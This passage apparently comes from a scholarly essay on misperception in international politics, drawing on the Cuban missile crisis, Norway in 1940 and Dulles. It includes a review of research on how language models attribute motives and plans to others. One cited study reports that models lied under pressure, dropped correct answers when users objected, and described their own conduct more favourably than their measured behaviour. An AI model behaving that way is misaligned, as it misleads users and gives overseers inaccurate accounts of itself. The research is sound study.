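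Khrushchev may not have known about the shooting when Kennedy's advisers began discussing it. The Soviet defense minister's written report to him is marked 10:45 the next morning, more than sixteen hours after the plane came down. In it, Ivanov and Malinovsky (1962) wrote that the plane was shot down to keep its photographs out of American hands, but they did not mention that Pliyev had been unreachable. Anyone who read only this report would probably conclude that the Soviet command had planned the attack.

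The defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, also sent Pliyev a telegram saying he had been "too hasty" (Malinovsky, 1962), a mild rebuke for an act that might have started a war. The standing orders were ambiguous, so the officers in Havana had not clearly disobeyed them. Moscow tightened its control afterwards. Firing the missiles was already banned, and on the evening of October 28 Malinovsky also ordered that no fighters be sent up, in case they collided with American planes.

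Cuban gunners, under orders from Fidel Castro rather than Moscow, had also fired at low-flying American aircraft that day. Perkovich (2018), in *The Other Terrifying Lesson of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that the Kennedys did not consider that Castro's forces were acting independently, so they did not realize that their warnings to Moscow would fail to reach someone who could start a war.

Kennedy's advisers made the opposite mistake about the two letters. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought there had been "an overruling in Moscow", and Thompson thought this was possible. But notes from the Soviet leadership's meeting on October 27, which became available decades later, show that Khrushchev himself proposed the new terms. Thompson was closer to the truth when he suggested that a newspaper column by Walter Lippmann, which had recommended trading the missiles in Turkey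 for those in Cuba, might have persuaded the Soviets that they could get more. Anastas Mikoyan, a senior Soviet leader, told the Cubans in November that the column had influenced the demand.

The advisers therefore mistook one man's change of mind for a split in the leadership, and a subordinate's independent action for a change of orders. A general tendency to see rivals as united would not predict the first mistake. Bundy could imagine Soviet leaders disagreeing, but the group still did not expect Soviet forces to do something their leaders did not want.

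Kennedy knew that such gaps existed on his own side. On the same day, an American U-2 flying from Alaska strayed over the Soviet Union, an episode that Vanity Fair has reconstructed from the pilot's unpublished journals and other sources. According to Roger Hilsman of the State Department, Kennedy responded to the news by saying that there was always somebody who didn't get the word. Khrushchev asked in his next letter whether the flight was a provocation.

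Soviet forces took great care to hide the missiles on the way to Cuba but did little to hide them once they arrived, and some analysts wondered whether Moscow had wanted the Americans to find them. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Yesin (2013), who served in one of the missile units as a young lieutenant, blames poor planning and rushed work. To protect the secret, only a few General Staff officers planned the operation. The central order for secrecy that hid the voyage so well thus also kept out the missile specialists, who knew how to hide the sites. The officers sent nets designed for Russia's coniferous forests to an island of palm groves, where the trees stood 10 to 20 meters apart. The leadership had also set an unrealistic deadline of November 1, so crews worked 16 to 18 hours a day in heavy rain and grew careless. American planes found five of the six sites.

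### A plan or a coincidence?

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on an observer's view of the other side's discipline. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a rival's leaders have a plan to escalate, and that such a plan would produce two particular incidents with probability 0.5. The incidents might be a missile fired at one aircraft and gunfire at another. If there is no plan, each incident could still happen on local initiative. Suppose the chance of this is 0.3 for each and the two are independent, so that both happen with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Then

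P(plan | both incidents) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.09) = 0.10 / 0.172 = 0.58

An analyst who thinks the rival's forces are highly disciplined might put the chance of local initiative at 0.1 for each incident. The chance of both happening without a plan is then 0.01, and the estimated chance of a plan rises to 0.10 / 0.108 = 0.93. The two analysts began with the same suspicion of the rival's leaders and saw the same incidents. They disagreed only about how often subordinates act alone. Because the calculation squares that figure, their threefold disagreement about it became a ninefold difference in the chance that both incidents happened without a plan.

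Local incidents are often not independent, however. By October 27 both the Soviet forces in Cuba and the Cubans expected an American attack within days, which made both more likely to shoot. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival's forces are on edge. If they are, each incident has a 0.5 chance of happening locally, and if they are calm, 0.1. The average is still 0.3, but the chance of both is now

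0.5 × (0.5 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.13

| Local initiative, if there is no plan | Chance of both incidents without a plan | Estimated chance of a plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 each, independent | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 each, independent | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 each on average, with a shared alarm | 0.13 | 0.49 |

Shared fear can lead two units to open fire on the same day, which looks coordinated even if nobody ordered it. If the observer's own threats caused the fear, the observer helped create the apparent coordination.

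An analyst can also find a pattern by choosing the incidents after they happen. Kennedy's advisers had many to choose from on October 27: the second letter, the U-2, the gunfire, the continuing work on the missile sites, and a Soviet ship still approaching the blockade although Khrushchev had promised to keep his ships away. Suppose ten different incidents might have caused alarm, each with an independent 0.1 chance of happening without a central plan. The probability of at least two happening is 0.26, compared with 0.01 for two specific incidents chosen in advance. Even if a plan were certain to produce at least two, the estimated probability of a plan would be only 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.26), or about 0.49.

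An estimate of 0.93 may still be right for some rivals. If subordinates in a tightly controlled army act alone only one time in ten, an analyst who assumes 0.3 will underestimate the chance of a plan.

### What experiments have tested

There is little experimental evidence that states see each other as more centralized than they are. Psychologists have tested several related ideas, and political scientists have studied how the public reacts to talk of a united enemy, but an experiment on hypothesis 9 would have to compare how coordinated a rival seems with how coordinated it is.

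People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. George Quattrone and Edward Jones (1980) had students at Princeton and Rutgers watch a student make a choice, then estimate how many others at that student's university would choose the same. They generalized more from one person to the group when the person came from the other university, mainly if they had no strong expectations about the choice. Seeing a group as alike is different from seeing it as centrally directed, since similar people may have no leader and a disciplined army may include people who agree about very little.

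Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, showed people sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which could describe an accident or a deliberate act. Those who had to answer quickly judged more of the acts intentional. Rosset inferred that people assume intention by default and need time and effort to see an act as accidental.

The effect of time pressure has not held up well. *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (2012) reports that people in a hurry were no more likely to judge acts intentional, and that people were faster and more consistent when they judged an act unintentional. In later experiments, occupying people's working memory while they judged such sentences did not increase intentional readings either. These results count against Rosset's explanation more than against the claim that people often overestimate intention.

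A bias of this kind would explain only part of why a rival seems centrally directed. Someone without the bias could correctly conclude that the missile crew in Cuba fired on purpose and still be wrong about who made the decision. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022) tested the intentionality bias and two other biases in three large experiments and found that groups were as susceptible as individuals. Making foreign policy in groups, as officials usually do, may therefore not correct the bias.

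*Framing States* (Altier and Kane, 2023) is closer to Jervis's subject. It examines what happens when politicians describe a hostile country as a single person, as in "China has taken advantage of the United States", instead of naming a leader or party. In State of the Union addresses and presidential debates from 1990 to 2018, politicians did this in 64 percent of their references to foreign countries. In three survey experiments with several thousand Americans, this wording increased support for broad sanctions and indiscriminate military strikes. The more united people thought a country was, the more willing they were to punish its whole population.

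The politicians may have used "China" as shorthand, so the 64 percent figure does not show what they believed. Altier and Kane also did not test whether people overestimated unity. If reading about a country as one actor made a respondent less sure that it was divided, that respondent may have moved toward the truth or away from it. Their result shows that perceived unity can make punishing everyone seem fair.

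There is even less research on how foreigners see divisions within the United States. Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025) note that few studies examine how foreign publics assess American politics. Their experiment in several countries tested whether party control and polarization affect trust in American nuclear promises, and found little evidence that stereotypes about the parties matter. Myrick and Wang, in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, tested how drawing attention to American polarization affects Chinese citizens' views on foreign policy. Both projects measure how people react when told about divisions, so they do not show how united people would otherwise have thought the country was.

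A laboratory game could test Jervis's hypothesis directly. Experimenters would let some teams agree on a strategy and keep the members of other teams from communicating, then ask opponents how much each team had coordinated. The hypothesis would gain support if opponents consistently credited the silent teams with plans but those teams' own members did not.

### Mistaking policy for disobedience

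An observer who has learned to expect a rival to be disorganized may miss a deliberate policy. When Soviet conduct in Eastern Europe became harsher after the Yalta conference in February 1945, some American officials thought that hard-liners in Moscow had overruled Stalin, although he was firmly in control. The belief appealed to them because it let them keep hoping for an agreement with a reasonable leader who needed only a little help against his colleagues.

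A subordinate's act can also become policy after it happens, so an observer who knows that it began without orders cannot assume that the leaders will undo it. In September 1931, officers of the Japanese army in Manchuria staged an explosion on a railway, blamed the Chinese and began to occupy the region without permission from Tokyo. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, at first avoided putting strong pressure on Japan because he feared it would weaken the civilian foreign minister, Shidehara Kijuro, against the army. Stimson was right about who had started the occupation, but the government in Tokyo could not or would not reverse it, and within a year Japan had formally recognized a puppet state there.

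Governments exploit this doubt. In early 2014, soldiers without insignia took control of Crimea, and Vladimir Putin said they were local self-defense forces. He acknowledged in April that Russian servicemen had been there. Such a denial does not have to convince anyone completely. A victim that thinks punishing an innocent government is as bad as letting a guilty one escape will retaliate only if it puts the chance of central direction above one half. It would retaliate at the table's estimate of 0.58 but not at 0.49. A government can bring the estimate below one half just by making its forces look a little less disciplined than they are.

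Jervis noted that Germany and Japan sometimes misinformed their own ambassadors, because an envoy who believes what he says deceives others more effectively. A foreign government that relied on such an ambassador would be making the mistake described in hypothesis 10, and his superiors would be counting on that.

A leader can also point to unruly subordinates to get concessions. On the evening of October 27, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry (1962), Kennedy said the military was demanding that the president arm the reconnaissance planes and return fire. The message implied that Khrushchev should settle before the president lost the ability to hold back. The pressure was real, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff had that day recommended a large air strike by Monday,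 followed by an invasion. But the president could refuse the military's advice, and he did not order a strike. A listener cannot learn much from such a warning alone, because a leader in full control would have the same reason to give it.

One defense is to hold a government responsible for whatever its forces do. In his television address on October 22, John Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack and retaliate against the Soviet Union. Moscow therefore had a strong reason to control its forces, since it could gain nothing by blaming a local commander. But if one officer had decided to launch a missile, the policy would have led to nuclear war. The danger was greater than Kennedy knew, because the Soviet forces in Cuba also had more than 100 smaller nuclear weapons for use against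 an invasion. According to Perkovich, no American knew about them until 1992.

Waiting to see what a rival's leaders do next is less risky when the harm so far is limited. A government that did not order an act can prevent a repeat, punish those responsible or offer compensation, all of which are harder than issuing a denial. Kennedy's advisers had discussed bombing the missile site at dawn on October 28. He chose to wait, and that morning Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles.

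## The motives and plans that language models read into others

People often see hostility, personal targeting or central planning in acts that have a more innocent explanation. Language models are less suspicious than people in the case that researchers have studied most closely, but in other experiments they are quicker than people to see a hidden connection behind a coincidence. These differences suggest that models did not simply absorb people's level of suspicion from human writing.

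### A whistleblower's motives

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) used a story set in a hospital, where Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either tells nobody, informs the hospital's compliance office, reports it to the authorities or goes to a national newspaper. Readers then rate twelve statements about Dr Bauer's reasons, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three statements cover each of four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest, and a wish to harm or humiliate someone.

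The human ratings came from an earlier study by Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues. One sample of 125 people read the story as a recent event in their own team, and the other, of 742 people, read it as something they had heard about later. Wu and Shi gave the story to Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model, and to four Claude models. For each ending, each model answered as 200 simulated people whose ages, genders and student status matched the human samples.

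When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, Gemma rated concern for others about one point higher than people did, and self-interest about one point lower. It rated the wish to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did across all four endings. The Claude models differed from people in the same directions on these three motives when Dr Bauer reported the fraud, by 0.08 to 1.71 points. The models rated duty higher than people did mainly when Dr Bauer went to the newspaper.

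When Dr Bauer kept quiet, Gemma gave lower ratings than people did for duty and concern for others. Like people, it rated a wish to harm as most likely when Dr Bauer went to the press.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, had already found the charitable pattern in five other models. People in the smaller sample rated the wish to harm 0.66 points higher when Dr Bauer reported than when Dr Bauer stayed silent, so they saw reporting as partly an attack on a colleague. Three of the five models, including GPT-4o, showed no such rise. The story never reveals Dr Bauer's real motive, so we cannot tell whether the models are too charitable or people are too cynical about whistleblowers.

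Rating scales also suggest motives that a reader might not have thought of, so Wu and Shi compared free-text answers too. In Brotzeller's research, 201 people read a similar story about an insurance employee and explained the employee's behavior in their own words. Depending on the ending, 8.5 to 16.3 percent of them mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at colleagues. Gemma mentioned such a wish in at most 1 percent of its answers. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the share rose to between 55 and 93 percent. When they instead added a sentence of similar length about moving an armchair, the share was between 0 and 7 percent. Gemma can evidently recognize malice, but it requires stronger cues in the story than people do.

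### Missing malice and added virtue

A model might give malice a low rating because it has not inferred any. Or it might have inferred malice but learned in post-training not to accuse people who report fraud. To separate these explanations, Wu and Shi examined Gemma's internal state with linear probes.

As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results into a single score. Researchers choose weights that give high scores to texts they know have a certain property and low scores to texts they know lack it. They can then use the same weights to look for that property in a new text.

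Wu and Shi trained a probe for each motive on short texts about 70 everyday events, such as telling a coach or a landlord about something. Each event appeared in four versions, which differed only in the sentence that explained why the person had acted. To compare the probe's score with the model's own rating, Wu and Shi put both on the same scale:

reading = (value for the story − average for texts stating the opposite motive) / (average for texts stating the motive − average for texts stating the opposite motive)

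They treated duty as the opposite of the wish to harm, and concern for others as the opposite of self-interest. A reading of 1 means the story resembles texts that state the motive outright, and 0 means it resembles texts that state the opposite motive. The table gives the readings for two of the endings.

| Motive | Compliance office: probe | Compliance office: rating | Authorities: probe | Authorities: rating |
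|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The probes found little self-interest or wish to harm, and the ratings for both were also low. The ratings for duty and concern for others were far above the probe readings. Wu and Shi concluded that malice was missing from the model's internal state and that the extra duty and concern appeared only when the model answered.

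The evidence that malice was absent is fairly good, because the probe detected malice when it was present. Its reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the story stated that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, and rose by 0.24 when the story only gave Dr Bauer a reason for resentment. A little suppression remains possible, because the probe readings for the wish to harm were 0.12 and 0.15 above the ratings. Oddly, these gaps lie at the edge of their own 95 percent confidence intervals.

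The evidence for added virtue is weaker. The probes were trained on texts that state a motive, whereas the story only implies that Dr Bauer felt a duty. If the model represents implied duty differently, the probe would miss some of it and the gap would look larger than it is. Wu and Shi point out that Gemma rated Dr Bauer as more dutiful than people in texts that state their sense of duty outright, but that may be because reporting medical fraud is a more serious duty than telling a coach about something.

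Wu and Shi also changed the model's internal state directly, a technique called steering. They subtracted the average numbers for texts about duty from those for texts about wanting to harm, and added part of the difference just before the model answered. Adding 88 percent of it raised the average rating for the wish to harm to the human level and brought the self-interest rating close to its human level. When they steered away from duty, the duty rating hardly moved until they had applied 80 percent of the difference, and then it fell steeply. By the time it matched people's ratings, the rating for concern for others was 0.81 points below people's.

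No single adjustment reproduced the human ratings of all four motives. Steering the model toward harm, for example, also raised its rating of concern for others, which was already too high. Wu and Shi could examine only Gemma in this way, so the Claude models' similar ratings may have other causes.

### Expecting people to be rational

Models can also overestimate how rationally people reason. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025, first released in 2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues asked models to predict people's choices between gambles. A simple standard of rationality is to choose the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. A 50 percent chance of $12 has an expected value of $6, so it beats a certain $5, though many people would take the $5.

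Across 9,831 problems, people's choices correlated at 0.48 with the choices that maximized expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict what people would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the choices that maximized expected value and only 0.61 with what people actually chose. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were closer to human behavior than its predictions for people were.

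People make a similar mistake about one another, interpreting other people's choices as if they were rational even though they often choose irrationally themselves. In a second task, GPT-4o inferred what people wanted from their choices, and its inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers. A model could therefore predict people's actions poorly and still explain them much as another person would.

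Later studies have mostly tested how models choose when they stand in for people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that models simulating participants in business experiments were more rational on average than the real participants, although they reproduced some human biases. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), models also play closer to the game-theoretic solution than people do in "beauty contests", where players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that thinking mode brought models' own choices closer to expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. If models predict people's choices from their own, better reasoning could make those predictions worse, but these studies did not test that.

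To see a plan in disorder, an observer must expect people to act rationally and also misjudge whose purpose an act served, as Kennedy's advisers did when a U-2 was shot down over Cuba. The gambles each involved only one person, so they cannot show whether a model would make the advisers' mistake.

### Connecting coincidences

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing it in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*. They gave people and nine models two stories that contained a suspicious coincidence. In one, the narrator misses a promotion after a surge in emails that might point to a coworker's influence. In the other, business owners raise their prices after a stay during which they could have agreed to. Participants rated how connected the events were from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain".

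People gave an average rating of 4.34 and the models 5.37. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.24. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the models' ratings but left them about 11 percent above people's. The models' ratings did change with the evidence. The four models that Mai and colleagues retested gave ratings of about 2.6 when the order of events counted against a connection, and between 6.6 and 7 when records showed that there had been a plot.

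Mai and colleagues treat an average above 4 as a sign of an illusion. This is debatable, because a price rise after a meeting is some evidence of an agreement if owners are more likely to raise prices then than at other times. But people who read the same stories were much less convinced, so the models at least infer more from such coincidences than people do. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), 14 models also accepted unsupported rumors built from true fragments, and sometimes added intentions that the fragments did not establish.

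These results seem to conflict with the whistleblower studies. GPT-4o was tested in both kinds of experiment. It rated the suspicious coincidences at 5.89, far above people's ratings, yet attributed no more hostility to a whistleblower than to someone who kept quiet. Its responses are therefore not generally trusting or suspicious. One explanation is that the coincidence stories hint at a plot, and Gemma also readily attributed malice once a story hinted at it. The models' training text may also portray whistleblowers more favorably than price-fixers.

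### Actors, observers and self-description

A model's explanation of a failure depends partly on whether the failure is its own. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 records of failed tasks, which GPT-5.1 wrote to leave the cause unclear. For instance, a program might have timed out because of a slow server or an error in the code. Each model read every record twice, once as the agent that had failed (the actor) and once as an outside reviewer (the observer). Each time, the model had to blame either the agent or its circumstances.

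Half of the records involved a human user and an agent, and half involved two agents. The table shows how often a model blamed circumstances when it was the actor but blamed the agent when it was the observer, and how often it did the reverse.

| Model | User and agent: excused itself only | User and agent: reverse | Two agents: excused itself only | Two agents: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 1% | 23% | 3% |
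| GPT-5 | 22% | 1% | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17% | 1% | 23% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% | 2% | 31% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | 4% | 29% | 3% |
| QwQ-32B | 18% | 3% | 25% | 4% |

Random changes of answer would go in both directions about equally often, so the difference between the two figures is the better measure of bias. This difference ranges from 4 to 25 points with a human user and from 13 to 26 points with two agents. GPT-5.1's figure with users is low because it blamed the agent in 94 percent of those records whichever role it played, not because it was impartial. This may be because post-training discourages models from blaming users.

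Li, Wu and colleagues then trained a small model to argue for its first reaction, then against it, before deciding. On financial questions with a known cause of failure, it identified that cause 71 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the best of the models without this training. In 5 percent of cases, it excused a failure as the actor but not as the observer, compared with 14 to 25 percent for the other models. However, the prompts had told the other models to play a defensive executor or a critical observer, so some of their bias came from following instructions.

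Models also describe their own conduct favorably before anything has gone wrong. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models misbehaved in tests, for example by lying under pressure or abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. They also asked the models to predict these rates for themselves and for "capable AI agents in general". For harmful behavior, the models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for agents in general.

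The models misbehaved more often than they predicted, so their favorable view of themselves was mistaken. Asking them about agents in general removed most of the underestimate. Their answers otherwise contained almost no information about how the particular model would behave. When models had only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predictions about themselves and their measured behavior was 0.04.

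Agents favored themselves only slightly when two of them shared responsibility. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, paired copies of Llama-3.3-70B in a foraging game that people had already played. Each partner chose one of nine positions, and positions with larger rewards carried a higher risk of attack by a predator. The pair foraged at the midpoint of the two choices and shared the result. Each partner then rated its own share of the credit or blame from 0 to 1. The agents took 0.031 more credit for successes than blame for failures, compared with 0.081 for people.

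This is related to Jervis's idea that leaders take too much credit for events they welcome. But Jervis wrote about influence over another government's decision, and the game measured responsibility for a result that both partners had helped cause. Okada and colleagues also tested only one model, with prompts that assigned each agent an attitude to risk.

### Post-training or the assigned role

Post-training makes models' answers kinder in some ways. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to 406 survey questions with those of real respondents. The models leaned toward socially approved answers and toward avoiding harm. In the Qwen2.5 family, post-training increased the lean toward kind answers at four of the five model sizes tested.

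It remains unclear why models read a whistleblower's motives so charitably. Li, Wang and colleagues measured charitable interpretations of other people separately, and many models scored close to the human average. Wu and Shi tested Gemma without post-training, but that version used so little of the rating scale that its ratings were uninformative. Its probe readings for the wish to harm were no higher than those of the post-trained version. Post-training therefore probably did not remove an earlier suspicion of whistleblowers, though it could still explain the extra virtue that models attribute to them.

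The role that researchers assign to the models is a less likely cause of the charity. In the whistleblower studies, the models answered as ordinary members of the public. Li, Wang and colleagues found that three models answered most kindly when they spoke for themselves, less kindly when they played a person, and least kindly when they predicted what that person would choose. Wu and Dreher found that changing the simulated person's age or student status made little difference to the ratings.

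Roles do affect other judgments. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, asked eight models whether an argument would change the mind of someone who had posted an opinion online. All eight judged persuasion less likely as observers than when playing the person. In the records of failed tasks, only the role changed between a model's two answers, so it must have caused the consistent shift in blame.

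But giving a model a hostile role may not be enough to make it think like a hostile person. Li, Wang and colleagues told three models to play people who were selfish and tolerant of harm. On questions about avoiding harm and helping others, the models' answers were still at least as kind as the average real respondent's.

### How to test for targeting

No study appears to have directly tested language models for either the self-as-target bias or perceived centralization. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025) used models to score people's answers about hostile intent, but did not test the models' own interpretations. Mai and colleagues made the narrator the possible victim in their promotion story, but did not compare it with a version in which someone else misses the promotion.

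A minimal test would keep an incident the same and change only who is harmed. Suppose an agent called Delta deletes a shared file during a routine cleanup, and the deletion ruins several hours of work. In one version the work belongs to the model taking the test, and in the other it belongs to an agent called Beta. Both versions contain the same log of what Delta did. The model estimates the chance that Delta meant to harm the owner of the work, and the experimenter calculates

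targeting effect = P(aimed | the model was harmed) − P(aimed | another agent was harmed)

A model that is charitable to everyone would give low estimates in both versions, but the difference between them could still reveal a bias. The incidents would have to be ambiguous enough for the estimates to differ, because two estimates near zero could not reveal one. If the difference had a standard deviation of 20 points across incidents, 100 incidents would be enough to estimate the average difference to within about 4 points.

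The experimenter should also include incidents that help the owner. If the model rates both harm and help as more likely to be aimed at it than at Beta, it is overestimating its own importance to Delta. If the effect appears only for harm, the model is reading hostility into Delta's actions. Testing models with and without post-training, and with and without an assigned role, would show whether either changes the effect.

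A positive difference would show that the model's judgment depends on who is harmed, but not which of the two estimates is wrong. A simulation could supply the correct probability. For example, an operator could deliberately slow down one agent in each run while random faults slow down three others. If nothing distinguishes the four slowdowns, the agents' estimates of the probability that their own was deliberate should average 25 percent.

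The same approach would work for perceived centralization. The model would read about two incidents caused by different units and estimate the chance that the units' leaders had ordered both. The units would belong to the model's own side in one version and to a rival in the other.

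## Fitting new evidence to an existing image of a rival

A government that thinks a rival is hostile, or tightly controlled from the center, will usually interpret the rival's next move to fit that belief. This is called assimilation, and it can sustain a misperception long after the evidence contradicts it. But careful thinkers also assimilate evidence, because nobody can interpret an ambiguous event without some idea of what is likely.

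### Seeing what one expects

Jervis based hypothesis 1, that people fit new information to the images they already hold, partly on an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman (1949). They showed playing cards to students for a fraction of a second. Some cards had the wrong color, such as a black three of hearts. Students recognized normal cards after 28 milliseconds on average but needed 114 for the trick cards, which they often mistook for normal ones. After recognizing one trick card, they identified others much faster.

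People who have never seen a black heart on a playing card have no category for it, and Jervis's hypothesis 4 extends this idea to governments. China in the mid-nineteenth century had no concept that fitted the Western powers, and it learned about them slowly. British and French leaders in the 1930s knew from Napoleon that a ruler could have unlimited ambitions, but they did not think Hitler was one. Jervis expected this kind of mistake to be the easiest to correct. He added that a government facing something entirely new may still learn sooner, because its responses go so badly wrong that it notices it has misunderstood the situation.

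According to hypothesis 2, people are more often too closed to new information than too open. Ward Edwards and other psychologists tested something similar in the 1960s with bags of poker chips. One bag holds 70 percent red chips and 30 percent blue, and another holds the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back, and 8 are red. The odds that it is the mostly red bag are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97 percent. People typically said 70 to 80 percent. They had no reason to be attached to either answer, so people can be slow to change their minds even without such an attachment.

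Later experiments also found the opposite error. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky (1992) argued that people underreact to a large amount of weak evidence and overreact to a small amount of striking evidence. If so, hypothesis 2 should hold for the steady flow of ambiguous reports that an embassy sends home, but a single dramatic event might change a leader's mind too much.

Leaders also base their images of a rival on past events. For at least ten years after Germany defeated France in 1871, most European statesmen thought Bismarck was planning further aggression, although his main aim was to keep what Germany had. He had fought three wars in seven years, so the statesmen's suspicion was reasonable at first, and his maneuvers to preserve the peace looked much like his earlier maneuvers to start wars. A leader can also think of an analogy before studying the new case. When President Harry Truman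 heard in 1950 that North Korea had invaded the South, he thought at once of Japan's invasion of Manchuria.

### Reasonable consistency and psycho-logic

In 1795 the French astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved between two observations. Since stars do not move like that, he crossed out one observation and put a question mark beside the other. The "star" was Neptune, which nobody would identify as a planet for another half century. Jervis did not think Lalande had been foolish, because observers often make mistakes and a scientist who gave up a good theory whenever a measurement disagreed with it would make little progress.

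Jervis defended decision-makers in the same way. Winston Churchill, like Neville Chamberlain, fitted each ambiguous piece of information into the theory he already had. He did not examine each Nazi action with an open mind to see whether the appeasers could explain it better. Jervis saw the same resemblance between two ambassadors in Berlin in 1939: Robert Coulondre of France, who recognized the threat, and Nevile Henderson of Britain, who did not. They had different theories, but it is hard to find a difference in how they selected and interpreted information.

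Jervis made an exception for the appeasers to the extent that they judged Hitler's intentions by how much they feared a war. To that extent, he thought they were also guilty of what the psychologists Robert Abelson and Milton Rosenberg called "psycho-logic", a pressure to make everything one likes fit together and to set it against everything one dislikes, whether or not there is a logical connection. For example, someone might think Hitler's aims are limited because a war would be terrible, even though the horror of war is no evidence about his aims.

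Jervis suspected psycho-logic when people held several separate beliefs that all supported the same policy. In late 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a military base in Finland. Finns who thought that granting it would be disastrous also tended to think Moscow would back down if Finland refused. Those who thought Finland could tolerate a base expected Moscow to fight. How much harm a base would do and whether Moscow would fight for it are largely separate questions, but each group's answers spared it a painful choice. The Finns who wanted to make concessions were probably right about both questions, so this pattern does not prove that a belief is false.

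In the United States, supporters of a nuclear test ban tended to believe that fallout was very harmful, that further tests would bring little technical progress and that a ban would make peace more likely. Opponents tended to disagree on all three points. If opinion on each point were evenly split and the answers were unrelated, only one person in four would take the same side on all three. However, this pattern may also arise because people get all their answers from the same source. Someone who trusts a particular group of scientists will adopt its views on both fallout and weapons technology, even without any wish for consistency.

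Jack Snyder's *Rationality at the Brink* (1978) applies the idea to the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders in a crisis want to avoid both war and a humiliating retreat, but avoiding one makes the other more likely. Snyder argued that in ambiguous circumstances leaders suppress this conflict and see the two aims as compatible, and that John Kennedy's reasoning fits this pattern. A leader might conclude, for example, that backing down now would bring a worse war later. That may be true, so the argument alone doesn't prove psycho-logic.

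In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis called the two kinds of consistency rational and irrational, according to a review on The Cove, an Australian Army website. He argued that irrational consistency often leads to policies that pursue too many goals at once and so achieve none of them.

### The ships off Norway

Early in April 1940, British aircraft sighted German warships heading north toward Norway. The British and Norwegians expected Germany to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and they took the ships' course as confirmation. The Admiralty passed on a report of a planned German landing at Narvik but called such reports doubtful. It also put ashore troops who had boarded cruisers for possible landings in Norway, so that the cruisers could join the hunt for the German ships. On April 9 German forces landed at ports from Oslo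 to Narvik.

Jervis used the case to illustrate hypothesis 14. Ships bound for the Atlantic and ships bound for Norway would have taken the same route at first, so the British could not tell from their early course where they were going. Jervis thought the British should have been less sure of their interpretation, though he did not consider it foolish.

This defense explains the ships' course but not all the other evidence. On April 8 a Polish submarine sank a German transport off southern Norway, and survivors in army uniform said they were going to Bergen. A raid into the Atlantic would not have needed soldiers in Bergen. The news reached Oslo and London the same day, but neither government acted on it in time.

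Germany made a similar mistake in November 1942. It detected an Allied convoy in the Mediterranean and took this as confirmation that the Allies were resupplying Malta. The convoy was carrying troops to invade French North Africa.

Before March 1939, Hitler claimed only areas where ethnic Germans lived, so his demands also fitted two theories: that he wanted to unite all Germans, or that he wanted to dominate Europe. When he took over the rest of the Czech lands, only the more ambitious aim could explain it, and many appeasers changed their minds. Jervis wondered what Britain would have done if Hitler had left the Czechs alone for a while and turned to Poland, where he could again claim to be acting for Germans. His actions would still have fitted both theories, and the appeasers might have kept their image of him for longer.

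### Dulles and the Soviet Union

John Foster Dulles was the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. In *The belief system and national images*, Holsti (1962) studied how Soviet behavior affected Dulles's image of the country. Holsti coded Dulles's public statements on four things: the hostility of Soviet policy, the country's strength, the success of its policies, and how good or bad the country was in general. When Dulles described Soviet policy as less hostile, he also tended to describe the country as weaker and less successful, but his general opinion of it hardly changed.

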